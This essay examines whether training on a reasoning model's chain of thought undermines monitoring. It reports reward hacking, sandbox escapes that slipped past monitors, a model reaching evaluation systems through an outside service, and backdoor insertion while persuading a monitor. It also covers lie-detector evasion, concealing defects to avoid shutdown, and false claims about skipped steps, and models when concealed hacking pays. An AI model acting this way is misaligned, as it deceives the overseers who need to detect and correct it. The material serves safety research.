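# Can a model's chain of thought be supervised and still be monitored?

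## How chains of thought are trained and monitored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a chain of thought (CoT) before it answers or acts. In this text, which is sometimes tens of thousands of words long, the model tries approaches, checks them and plans what to do. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, credits OpenAI's o1 with making such models popular in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe, and reasoning has since become standard in new releases.

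Because the text is mostly in ordinary language, developers can search it for signs of misbehaviour. There is far too much for people to read, so a second language model, called a monitor, usually reads it and flags suspicious cases. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one frontier model now typically reviews both the actions of another and the reasoning behind them. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that OpenAI does this with the agents it runs internally. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a person.

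Monitors can catch far more misbehavior when they can read a model's reasoning. When the evaluation group METR (2026) gave agents a secret side task, access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the monitors' catch rate by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of its reasoning, or because monitors caught it very often even without them. Monitoring actions alone is becoming less reliable. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it actually made, compared with under 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests.

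When a monitor finds bad reasoning in a model's chain of thought, the developer can train the model until that reasoning disappears. Many safety researchers warn against this because the model may stop writing the reasoning down but keep behaving the same way. Developers already shape reasoning in several ways, however, and it is unclear whether all of them do harm. Following a single task through training can show where the harm might arise.

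### One coding task, from prompt to reward

Suppose a prompt asks for a function that turns Roman numerals into ordinary numbers and includes three tests: IV should give 4, XII should give 12, and MCMXC should give 1990.

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text, it could continue a prompt in many ways. Developers therefore commonly begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training the model to imitate examples that each contain a prompt, a long chain of thought and a good answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes this stage as a "cold start" for the training that follows. After SFT, the model writes a chain of thought before answering, roughly in the style of the examples, so the choice of examples already influences how it reasons.

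The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the Roman numerals, each with its own chain of thought and code. A grader, here a short program, runs each attempt's code against the three tests and returns 1 if all pass and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the algorithm that Xiong and colleagues used, subtracts the group's average from each score. If two attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so the passing attempts get +0.75 and the failures get −0.25, before some rescaling. An update to the model's weights then makes the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failures less probable. This includes the tokens of the chain of thought, although the grader checks only the code.

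Now suppose that one of the two passing attempts cheated. Its chain of thought contains the line "the tests only use three numerals, so I can just return those three values", and its code is a table with three entries. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The grader gives the table the same score as an honest solution, so the update reinforces both the shortcut and the sentence that reveals it. A monitor that reads the sentence can easily catch the cheating. A monitor that reads only the code would probably catch it too, since there are only three lines to check, but it might miss a similar shortcut in a change thousands of lines long.

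### Why grading only the outcome leaves the reasoning free

If a developer deducts points whenever the model's final message admits to a shortcut, the final messages will soon contain no such admissions. This is a poor fix, but something similar happens whenever a grader gives higher scores to answers that look good. Neither kind of grading puts comparable direct pressure on the chain of thought, because the grader does not see it.

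*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with authors from several leading laboratories, compares the chain of thought to a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce each token. Training shapes both only through what they contribute to an answer that scores well, so both can hold things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

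Before reasoning models, people got step-by-step working by asking a chat model for it. The working was part of the answer, so it was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) likens the reasoning of an RL-trained model to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. The comparison is fair but limited, because a lack of punishment allows the model to be candid without encouraging it. Outcome-only RL strengthens reasoning that helps produce a passing answer, and it gives the model no reason to write a line whose only use would be to inform a reader.

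### Monitorability, faithfulness and legibility

Developers want chains of thought to be monitorable. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating on its tests. It depends on the monitor as well as the model. People often confuse monitorability with faithfulness and legibility, but a chain of thought can lack any one of the three and still have the other two. Faithfulness is how fully the chain of thought reflects what caused the answer, and legibility is how easily a reader can understand it.

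Guan and colleagues give an example of a chain of thought that is not fully faithful but can still be monitored. A model doing long multiplication uses 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The chain of thought is strictly incomplete, but a monitor that can supply the product itself can follow every step.

If a model records all its reasoning in a dense shorthand, a human reviewer can't read it, but a monitor that has learned the shorthand can still detect a plan to cheat. The chain of thought is then illegible to the reviewer but still monitorable by that monitor, and it is as faithful as it would be in ordinary language.

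Monitorability can fail on its own when the model makes an honest mistake. Suppose it mistakes an insecure call to an encryption function for a safe one and gives all its reasons in plain English. A monitor that makes the same mistake will understand the reasoning but miss that the code is insecure. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things monitoring should detect, so this counts as a failure even though the model hid nothing.

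Guan and colleagues consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement and hard or impossible to measure. They care about gaps in the chain of thought only where the gaps affect what a monitor can detect. A missing sentence about the three test values therefore matters, unlike a missing multiplication fact.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a model will write such a sentence in the first place.

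One reason a model writes out its reasoning is that some tasks require it. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which compute each token by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it out as a token and then takes that token as input. A computation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore run through written text. On a sufficiently hard task, the chain of thought serves as the model's working memory, and the model fails without it.

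The other is propensity, a tendency to think out loud even when the task doesn't require it. Pretraining on human writing makes models strongly inclined to use language as people do, and they often write down far more than they need.

Neither is a guarantee. Korbak and colleagues point out that a model could in principle use words whose meanings no reader can decode. It could also write down only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the rest in its activations.

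The Roman-numeral cheat appears in the chain of thought only because of the model's propensity to write it there. Noticing that a table with three entries will pass doesn't take a long computation, and a capable model could write the table without comment. This is why training pressure tends to reduce propensity first. If a grader penalises the sentence that reveals the cheat, a model that omits it still passes the tests and scores higher. If the model had needed the text to solve the problem, omitting it would have meant failing the tests, and RL would have pushed against the omission.

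Google's figures from a small training run, separate from its production models, fit this account. The run put direct pressure on the model's thoughts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, so the model evidently did not need to put those hacks into words to carry them out. Over the same period, solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common in relative terms. In a comparable run without access to the thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

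Necessity is harder for a grader to remove, since it depends on how much a model can work out without writing. But that capacity is growing for other reasons. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), from OpenAI, reports that better text prediction in the pretrained model improves unwritten reasoning, as do some changes of architecture. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* finds that, without a chain of thought, models like GPT-5.5 answer questions that take people about three minutes with 50% reliability, and that this time span has doubled roughly every year since 2019. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests of unwritten reasoning, the newer GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond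 about six. The Redwood and AISI figures are not directly comparable because the problems differ. Still, as fewer tasks require written reasoning, monitoring has to depend more on propensity.

Propensity is also less reliable if models can choose what to write in their chains of thought. Researchers measure this ability as CoT controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about its chain of thought, such as to leave out a given topic. Early tests by OpenAI were reassuring because models had surprisingly little control, and had even less after more post-training (the training that follows pretraining). Pachocki's later work finds that RL and model-generated training data can increase controllability. More control makes a model better able to hide its reasoning, though it may not do so.

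### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's 2025 suite consists of 13 evaluations, of three kinds.

- **Intervention tests** change something in the model's situation and ask whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the behaviour changed. A researcher might slip a hint towards one answer into the prompt and check whether the monitor notices the model relying on it.
- **Process tests** use problems with few routes to a solution, such as a mathematics problem that yields only to certain theorems. Experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the one the model took.
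- **Outcome-property tests** apply where researchers can establish a fact about the result independently, for instance that a program cheated on its tests. The monitor has to predict that fact from what it reads.

All three produce a score called g-mean², which is the monitor's true positive rate multiplied by its true negative rate. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 attempts that cheat, its true positive rate (also called recall) is 0.9. If it passes 80 of 100 honest attempts, its true negative rate is 0.8, and its score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Multiplying the rates prevents a monitor from scoring well without distinguishing cheating from honest attempts. A monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but a true negative rate of zero, so it scores zero. One that flips a coin scores 0.25.

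A developer cannot tell from a score of 0.72 whether the monitor is good enough to use. If the model cheats on only one attempt in a thousand, this monitor will probably catch it but will also raise about 200 false alarms. That many would overwhelm a team of human reviewers, but may be tolerable if the model just tries again after each alarm, a case that Korbak and colleagues mention.

Intervention tests have to account for the fact that a model may give the hinted answer even without the hint. OpenAI's researchers run each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without. If the hinted answer appears in 18 runs with the hint and 3 without, the hint explains about 15 of the 18, and the score has to adjust for the other 3. When a hint has no real effect but chance produces a small difference, the score penalizes the monitor for missing an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues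 found this problem in a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Monitorability had seemed to fall late in a large RL run, but the model had mostly stopped responding to the intervention. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to compute the score. A falling score is therefore weak evidence of hidden reasoning until someone has checked whether the model still responds to the intervention.

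Using this measure, OpenAI found that monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and outputs alone in almost every setting, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Scores rose at first over two frontier RL runs, then changed little. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar pattern in two small open models trained with rewards only for correct answers and proper format. Scores rose by between 0.06 and 0.17 in the first 300 training steps, depending on the training data. They rose much less after that, and with mathematics data they fell by 0.04. The early gains came with narrower, more predictable output and closer attention to the prompt, and Xiong and colleagues found little sign that answers depended more on the reasoning than before.

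RL that grades only outcomes did not ruin monitorability at the scales these groups studied. Whether this still holds at the frontier is less clear. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported at the release of GPT-6 Astra that the model was better at avoiding monitoring. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

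### How training can touch the reasoning

Korbak and colleagues name two kinds of training pressure that could make matters worse. Under direct supervision, the content or form of the chain of thought affects the score or the choice of training examples. Indirect pressure is any effect that training has on the chain of thought when no grader reads it. How much of either a model can undergo before monitorability suffers was an open question when they wrote. The main possibilities, from the most direct to the least, are these:

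- A grader scores the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, for example by deducting points when a monitor finds a plan to cheat.
- A grader scores some other quality of the reasoning, such as correct steps, brevity or readable language.
- Developers select the reasoning that the model will imitate, by composing SFT examples or by discarding samples that fail a check.
- A grader that should see only the answer receives the reasoning by mistake, and the pressure is direct whether or not anyone intended it.
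- The grader sees only answers and actions. Pressure can still leak through, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, and a habit of making answers look good may spread from one to the other.

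## The argument against training on what the monitor reads

The most direct way to use a monitor in training is to penalize the model whenever the monitor flags its chain of thought. The main argument against this is that the penalty depends only on whether the monitor raises a flag, so RL may well teach the model to hide its cheating instead of working honestly.

### From Goodhart's law to a ban

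The worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's work on monetary policy. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, quote its usual form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The number of times a monitor flags a model is a reasonable measure of how often the model cheats, as long as nobody has trained the model to lower that number.

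Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the idea to AI in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of "unaligned thoughts" selects partly for better thoughts and partly for bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The item ends: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Yudkowsky was writing before reasoning models existed, about tools for reading a network's internals, but the argument extends easily to a monitor that reads text. Most of the later disagreement is about how much of each kind of thought the training produces, which the argument leaves open.

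Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, turned the argument into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025). For a reasoning model, the output X is the answer or action, the method M is the reasoning that produces it, and the technique T is the monitor developers use to analyse M. Mowshowitz writes, "You train on [X]. Only [X]. Never [M], never [T]." He argues that developers need T to detect misbehaviour, and that a model trained on T learns to defeat it. The post was a response to an OpenAI experiment of March 2025, which Korbak and colleagues cite as evidence that directly shaping a chain of thought can make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is less strict. It advises developers, "all else equal", against training chains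 of thought to "look nice".

Goodhart's law is a rule of thumb, so it can't settle whether a particular penalty will backfire. For that, the argument needs five premises:

1. The monitor is imperfect, so it misses some misbehaviour.
2. Misbehaviour still pays. An attempt that cheats and escapes the monitor scores higher than an honest one.
3. The model is able to misbehave without writing anything that the monitor would flag.
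4. Training reaches this concealed misbehaviour and does not settle on honest work.
5. The warning that developers lose is worth more than any improvement in behaviour.

If one of the first four claims is false, the penalty shouldn't teach concealment. If only the last is false, the penalty does teach concealment, but the developer may reasonably accept that.

### A toy calculation

Suppose a model can do a task honestly, hack it openly, or hack it secretly. Its reward is the task score minus L times the chance that the monitor flags it, where L is the size of the penalty.

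| Behaviour | Task score | Chance of a flag | Reward at L = 0 | Reward at L = 1 | Reward at L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 2% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Open hacking | 0.9 | 95% | 0.90 | −0.05 | −8.60 |
| Concealed hacking | 0.9 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 |

Without a penalty, training rewards open and concealed hacking equally, so the model has no reason to hide its cheating. At L = 1, open hacking earns the least reward and concealed hacking the most, more than twice as much as honest work. With any penalty, concealed hacking earns 0.85 × L more than open hacking.

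Honest work earns more reward than concealed hacking only if the penalty for hacking's extra flags exceeds the gain from its higher task score. Hacking's task score is 0.5 higher and its flag rate is 0.08 higher, so L, the penalty per flag, has to exceed 0.5/0.08 = 6.25.

At L = 10, false alarms halve the reward for honest work, so training also favours honest attempts that don't trigger them. A model might write that a table of three values would pass the tests, then reject the idea because the user wants a general function. A developer would like to read that remark, but a heavy penalty discourages it if the monitor sometimes wrongly flags it as a plan to cheat.

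The 10% flag rate can also fall as the model gets better at concealment. At 5%, L has to exceed about 17, and at 3% it has to exceed 50. Once the monitor flags concealed hacking no more often than honest work, no penalty is large enough.

Changing the task score works much better. Suppose the developer improves the grader so that either kind of hacking scores only 0.1. Honest work, at 0.4, now scores higher even with no penalty. At L = 1 the rewards are 0.38 for honest work, −0.85 for open hacking and 0.00 for concealed hacking. Concealed hacking still scores higher than open hacking, but honest work scores higher than both at every L, so the incentive to conceal disappears. For the Roman-numeral task, the developer could get this result by adding tests that the prompt doesn't show, which the three-entry table would fail.

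### Errors that a model can learn

Nobody in this debate thinks monitors are perfect. AISI revised the monitor it uses to detect cheating several times and checked it against cases people had identified by hand, but still presents the resulting counts as lower bounds.

It matters more whether the monitor's errors follow a pattern. If a monitor missed one hack in twenty purely at random, a model could not improve its odds by changing its wording, and it would learn nothing from the misses. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a model that learns to please them learns their errors too. The same should hold for a language-model monitor. If it tends to accept a hack that the reasoning describes as a simplification, RL can reinforce that description.

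Developers can respond by improving the monitor, which helps in the toy calculation. Raising the flag rate for concealed hacking from 10% to 60% brings the required L below 0.9. But the monitor then has to detect hacking in text that training has selected for getting past it, a much harder task than before.

### Making misbehaviour pay less

A better grader removes the second premise, which some researchers think is the whole problem. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, whom *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes at length, argues that developers can give feedback on the reasoning or on outcomes but should not mix the two. Feedback on the reasoning alone is probably safe, but Kokotajlo expects that it won't produce the most capable models. Feedback on outcomes alone produces plenty of reward hacking, which developers can see in the chain of thought. In the toy example, too,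 the incentive to conceal comes from rewarding the hack while penalizing the model for mentioning it. With the task score removed and L = 1, honest work earns −0.02, concealed hacking −0.10 and open hacking −0.95, so honest work scores highest.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that gradient descent, the procedure that updates a model's weights, generally finds the easiest way to do well on a task. If the only way to do well is to defeat the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If there is also an honest way, defeating the detector only has to be harder than doing well honestly, which Nanda calls "a much lower bar".

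Developers may be unable to meet even the lower bar on some tasks. Some training tasks will be harder than the developer realises, and a few will be impossible by accident. AISI once misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that no model could solve it. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to get at AISI's evaluation systems. The test involved no training reward, but the same mistake in a training task would reduce the honest score to zero. In the toy calculation, L would then have to exceed 0.9/0.08, or about 11, before honest failure beat concealed hacking.

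Repairing graders is also one of the best uses of a monitor, since a developer who reads about a hack in the chain of thought can see which test to fix. Korbak and colleagues warn that even this could put a kind of evolutionary pressure on the reasoning over several training runs, because developers fix the hacks they can read about and leave the others. This pressure is much weaker than that of a penalty on every attempt, and the repair at least stops the hack from earning reward.

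### Whether a model can hide its reasoning

Concealing a hack sacrifices little of the task score only if the model can carry out the hack without written reasoning. If leaving out the plan cut hacking's task score from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward for concealed hacking at L = 1 would be 0.20, well below the 0.38 for honest work. This premise therefore looks strongest for simple shortcuts and weakest for long, complex schemes, although a model could also write its reasoning in misleading terms.

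*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that tested both possibilities. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors (hidden weaknesses) into code without alerting a monitor. When the only monitor read just the finished code, the model used its reasoning to design more sophisticated backdoors. When the only monitor also read the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the backdoor was harmless. With both monitors in use, the model could no longer use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the monitor that read it.

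So this model could easily hide a plan from one monitor but not from two. The essay treats this as evidence that developers can safely train against monitors that are strong and varied enough. That seems a fair reading for a model from early 2025. Newer models can do much more reasoning without writing it down, though, so they could perhaps design a backdoor without writing anything about it for the reasoning monitor to read.

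### Whether training reaches concealment

RL can reinforce only what the model tries. Suppose one attempt in a thousand is a concealed hack and the model makes eight attempts at each task. About one group of attempts in 125 will then contain a concealed hack, and a long training run will reinforce concealed hacking many times. If the rate were one in a billion, training might end before one occurred. Mowshowitz therefore expects models to get caught hacking at first, learn not to hack under a little pressure, and learn under a lot more pressure to fool the monitor, which is the better solution but harder to find. A developer who stops training early may see only the drop in hacking.

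Cundy and Gleave tested when training gets that far. They used a lie detector that reads a model's activations rather than its reasoning. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, an app's internal log records that it recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. They labelled the answers to imitate reviewers who prefer a lie unless the detector warns them about it. An undetected lie was worth 2, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1.

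With a detector that caught 57% of the lies in the dataset, a lie earned an average reward of 0.43 × 2 − 0.57 = 0.29, far less than the truth did. Yet after training with GRPO, 93% of the answers in a sample were lies. The model had learned to tell lies like those the detector missed, so the 57% figure no longer applied. The toy calculation has the same weakness, because the required L depends on a flag rate that training can change.

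A better detector reversed the result. When it caught 95% of the dataset's lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies. The change was abrupt. Models trained with GRPO lied more than 85% of the time once the detection rate fell below about 75%. The reward model learns to predict the labels and then scores the trained model's answers. Cundy and Gleave suggest that, with a very good detector, the data contained too few undetected lies for the reward model to learn to give them high scores.

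The training method also affected how often the model lied. With DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers and does not let the model try its own, the lying rate stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates. With GRPO, at a detection rate of about 70%, lying fell towards zero as the researchers strengthened the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from an honest starting model. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At the weakest setting, nearly every answer followed the same template, beginning with "Responding with caution".

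This is the best evidence here that training against a detector can produce honesty, and it counts against any version of the argument that treats concealment as inevitable. But the main experiments used an 8-billion-parameter model that already had honesty training. Cundy and Gleave note that larger models may learn to evade a detector from fewer examples, and that developers of reasoning models are using ever weaker KL penalties. Steven Byrnes, another researcher quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, doubts that moderate optimisation can keep working. He argues that strong optimisation against a fixed judge should eventually produce a model that fools it, while optimisation weak enough to be safe may be too weak to correct a model that keeps learning and drifting.

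### What the warning is worth

Suppose that, of every 100 attempts, 60 are honest and 40 are open hacks, with the flag rates in the table. The monitor flags about 39 attempts, and 97% of those it passes are honest. Then the developer adds a penalty, and all 40 open hacks become concealed ones. The model cheats as often as before, but the monitor now flags only about five attempts, so cheating appears to have fallen. Only 62% of the attempts it passes are honest, barely more than the 60% there would be with no monitor.

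A more favourable case is harder to judge. Suppose the penalty replaces half of the hacks with honest work and leads the model to conceal the rest. Cheating falls from 40 attempts to 20, but the number of hacks that escape the monitor rises from 2 to 18. This halves the harm if nobody was acting on the flags, but makes it nine times as frequent if the developer was blocking every flagged attempt. The premise that the warning is valuable therefore depends heavily on what developers do with it. Google's small training run involved no such trade-off, because signs of hacking became more common even as the reasoning mentioned it less.

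*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (Matt MacDermott, 2025) compares training against a detector with using it only as a final check. In its example, 10% of training methods yield an aligned model, one that reliably does what its developers intend. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights can make a misaligned model pass. If the developer trains against the detector, the model will pass, and the chance that it is aligned probably stays at about 10%. If the developer instead runs the detector at the end and discards every model that fails, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, because out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones.

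The final check is expensive because only 180 of the 1,000 models pass, so a developer would have to train between five and six models on average to get one that does. It also needs a decent test and some good training methods. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass, the check raises the chance of getting an aligned model to about 2%. Unlike discarding whole models, discarding individual samples during training can still change what a model learns. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment. It recommends training on some and holding others in reserve, since what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

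Nanda similarly objects that all training optimises some proxy for the behaviour developers want, so it is odd to allow this for outputs but forbid it for a model's internals without evidence. Bronson Schoen, quoted in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, answers that the difference is whether developers still have a detector they have not trained against. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the internals. After training on the internals, a developer may have nothing left to check. Nanda replies that internals can be probed in many ways, and that if one kind of probe breaks, another may still work.

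Schoen's answer seems to me the better defence of Mowshowitz's rule, because it explains why training on outputs can be acceptable even though outputs can also be gamed.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whom the same essay discusses, objects even to training on outputs, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that grading outputs can also affect the reasoning indirectly.

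How much a developer should give up to avoid training on the chain of thought depends on what other checks are available. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists three jobs for oversight: auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. A readable chain of thought helps with all three, and penalizing its content during training can damage all three at once. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* adds that developers who can detect misalignment can use the detector to study which remedies work. They lose that ability too if the detector no longer picks up misalignment.

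Even so, Korbak and colleagues do not call for an absolute ban on supervising the reasoning. They write that developers might be right to do it if it dramatically improved a model's alignment and made the model only slightly harder to monitor. They think it plausible, though far from clear, that a method with these effects exists, and they warn that a firm commitment to preserve chains of thought in their present form could keep researchers from finding it. But to know that alignment had improved, developers would need evidence other than the reasoning they had just trained.

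### Hubinger's objection

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, agrees that developers should probably not optimise against chains of thought, but worries that people treat abstaining as a solution. In a comment that Mowshowitz reprints, Hubinger points out that a sufficiently smart deceptive model can choose not to reveal its deception in its chain of thought. Setting L to zero in the toy calculation removes the reward for concealment, but it doesn't stop a model that has its own reasons to conceal, such as expecting its developers to retrain it or shut it down.

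In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects from customers. Other documents described a monitor that read the model's chain of thought and would have the model shut down if it found reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, and the researchers applied no RL pressure to the chain of thought. The model nevertheless kept denying defects and made its strategy harder to read. Later training largely reversed this habit.

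The result shows that knowing about a monitor can be enough to cause this behavior, but not how often it would happen unprompted, because the researchers had deliberately taught this model to deceive and told it about the monitor. Models learn from public text, which now includes a great deal about chain-of-thought monitoring, and Mowshowitz advises developers to assume that a sufficiently capable model will not treat its scratchpad as private.

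Hubinger's objection limits what developers can infer from a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour, but it gives them no reason to start penalising those that do. A penalty would teach models that had no plan to deceive anyone to hide their reasoning, which is still the reasoning most worth reading.

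## Deliberative alignment: teaching a model to reason about its rules

Developers can also change the content of a chain of thought without penalising anything in it. In deliberative alignment, a model learns by imitation to recall its developer's written rules, known as a specification, and to work out in its reasoning how they apply. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method, which the company used on its o-series reasoning models. Earlier methods used written rules only to label answers as good or bad, so the model had to infer the rules from the labels.

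OpenAI trains on chains of thought in this way even though its own researchers warn against optimising them. Whether the training is consistent with that warning depends mostly on what the grader reads at each stage.

### One request through the training

OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful without any safety data, so it will also answer dangerous requests. Suppose that in one training prompt, a user asks which payment method to use for a porn site so that the police can't trace the owner. OpenAI puts the rules for the prompt's category, such as illicit behaviour, before the prompt. The model then writes a chain of thought and an answer. With the rules in its context, it will probably write that the user wants to avoid the police, cite the rule against helping people break the law, and refuse.

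A judge, another model with access to the same rules, scores the example, and OpenAI keeps only the examples that score well. According to BlueDot Impact, which offers AI courses, the judge reads both the chain of thought and the answer at this stage. It should reject an example that recommends a payment method, and it might also reject one that refuses without considering the rules.

OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the user's question, the reasoning about the rules and the refusal. The model can no longer copy the rules from the prompt, so it has to learn them to reproduce the reasoning.

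In the RL stage that follows, the model answers prompts and the same judge scores the answers against the rules. BlueDot reports that the judge now sees only the prompt and the final answer, so that the model doesn't learn to hide bad thoughts. Halstead and Westover, in a post on deception by OpenAI's models, also describe a judge that cannot see the reasoning during RL. If the model refuses to recommend a payment method, its score doesn't depend on whether its reasoning discussed the rules carefully or skipped them.

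OpenAI published part of o1's reasoning about a version of this question encoded in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. The user told the model to respond without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the question, noted that the user was trying to trick it, and went through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing. It then refused in one sentence. The model probably had to write out the decoding, but it may not have needed to discuss the policy, since a model that had simply learned to refuse such requests would have given the same answer.

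### Results on harmful requests

In 2024, OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. o1 was better at refusing jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to break its rules, and at answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. A stricter model usually answers fewer of those harmless questions, so improving on both was an advance at the time. o1 also handled kinds of requests that its safety training had not covered.

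Academic groups have since tried the method on open models, with weaker results. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, fine-tuned two 8-billion-parameter models on 500 examples of reasoning that cited detailed safety rules. For Llama 3, this lowered the success rate of a jailbreak called PAIR from 44% to 38%. Training on refusals without reasoning lowered it to 37%, but made the model much less helpful with harmless requests. Training on reasoning from a brief rule and some worked cases lowered it further, to 30%.

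In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used reasoning models as teachers for six other open models. The students learned to reason about safety but sometimes still gave unsafe answers. When the researchers drew eight answers to each harmful prompt, the students answered safely more than half the time on many of the prompts they had failed on the first try.

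When a student gave an unsafe answer, its activations tended to be closer to those of the same model before fine-tuning. Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose, from eight answers, the one that least resembled the original model, which cut successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, depending on the benchmark. The method still helped after RL. A student can therefore learn the form of safety reasoning while still giving some answers that reflect its behavior before fine-tuning. OpenAI's models may have less of this problem because OpenAI trains a model on examples of its own reasoning, whereas these students imitated a different and often stronger model.

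### Whether imitation counts as supervision

Deliberative alignment directly supervises the chain of thought, since the content of the reasoning affects which examples the model learns from. OpenAI also writes that the chain of thought "is supervised in addition to other model output" during fine-tuning. Mowshowitz's rule against training on anything but outputs, read literally, would forbid this method.

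The case for an exception is that imitation doesn't reward concealment. The OpenAI experiment of March 2025 that prompted Mowshowitz's rule did. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues based a coding agent's reward partly on passing tests and partly on the verdict of a monitor that read its reasoning. A little of this training improved the agent, but with more, it kept cheating while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Melody Guan, the first author of the deliberative alignment paper, also worked on this experiment.

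Baker's agent could try different approaches, and those that hacked the tests without saying so scored well. A model that imitates fixed examples doesn't explore or receive rewards, so at this stage it will learn to conceal misbehaviour only if the examples contain concealed misbehaviour that the judge missed. A model writing about payment methods with the rules in its prompt is unlikely to produce any. The model is rewarded once RL begins, but the judge doesn't read its reasoning and so can't lower its score for what the reasoning says.

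This defence covers OpenAI's recipe but not every method with a similar name. Jin and colleagues later developed a variant whose RL stage rewards the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, so their model can be rewarded for reasoning that looks good, an incentive OpenAI's recipe avoids. They scored safety on final answers alone, so a model that had learned to write misleading reasoning could have scored just as well.

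A judge who can't see the reasoning can't check a model's claims about how it reached its answer. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to work through a slow factoring program for the number 6,340,427, with no shortcuts, and then to say whether it had skipped any steps. The model took shortcuts, missed both factors (1,861 and 3,407) and frequently assured the user that it had skipped nothing. In one case, the summary of its reasoning showed that it knew it had. Halstead and Westover argue that RL could teach models to make such false claims, since a judge who sees only the answer will prefer a model that claims to have followed instructions.

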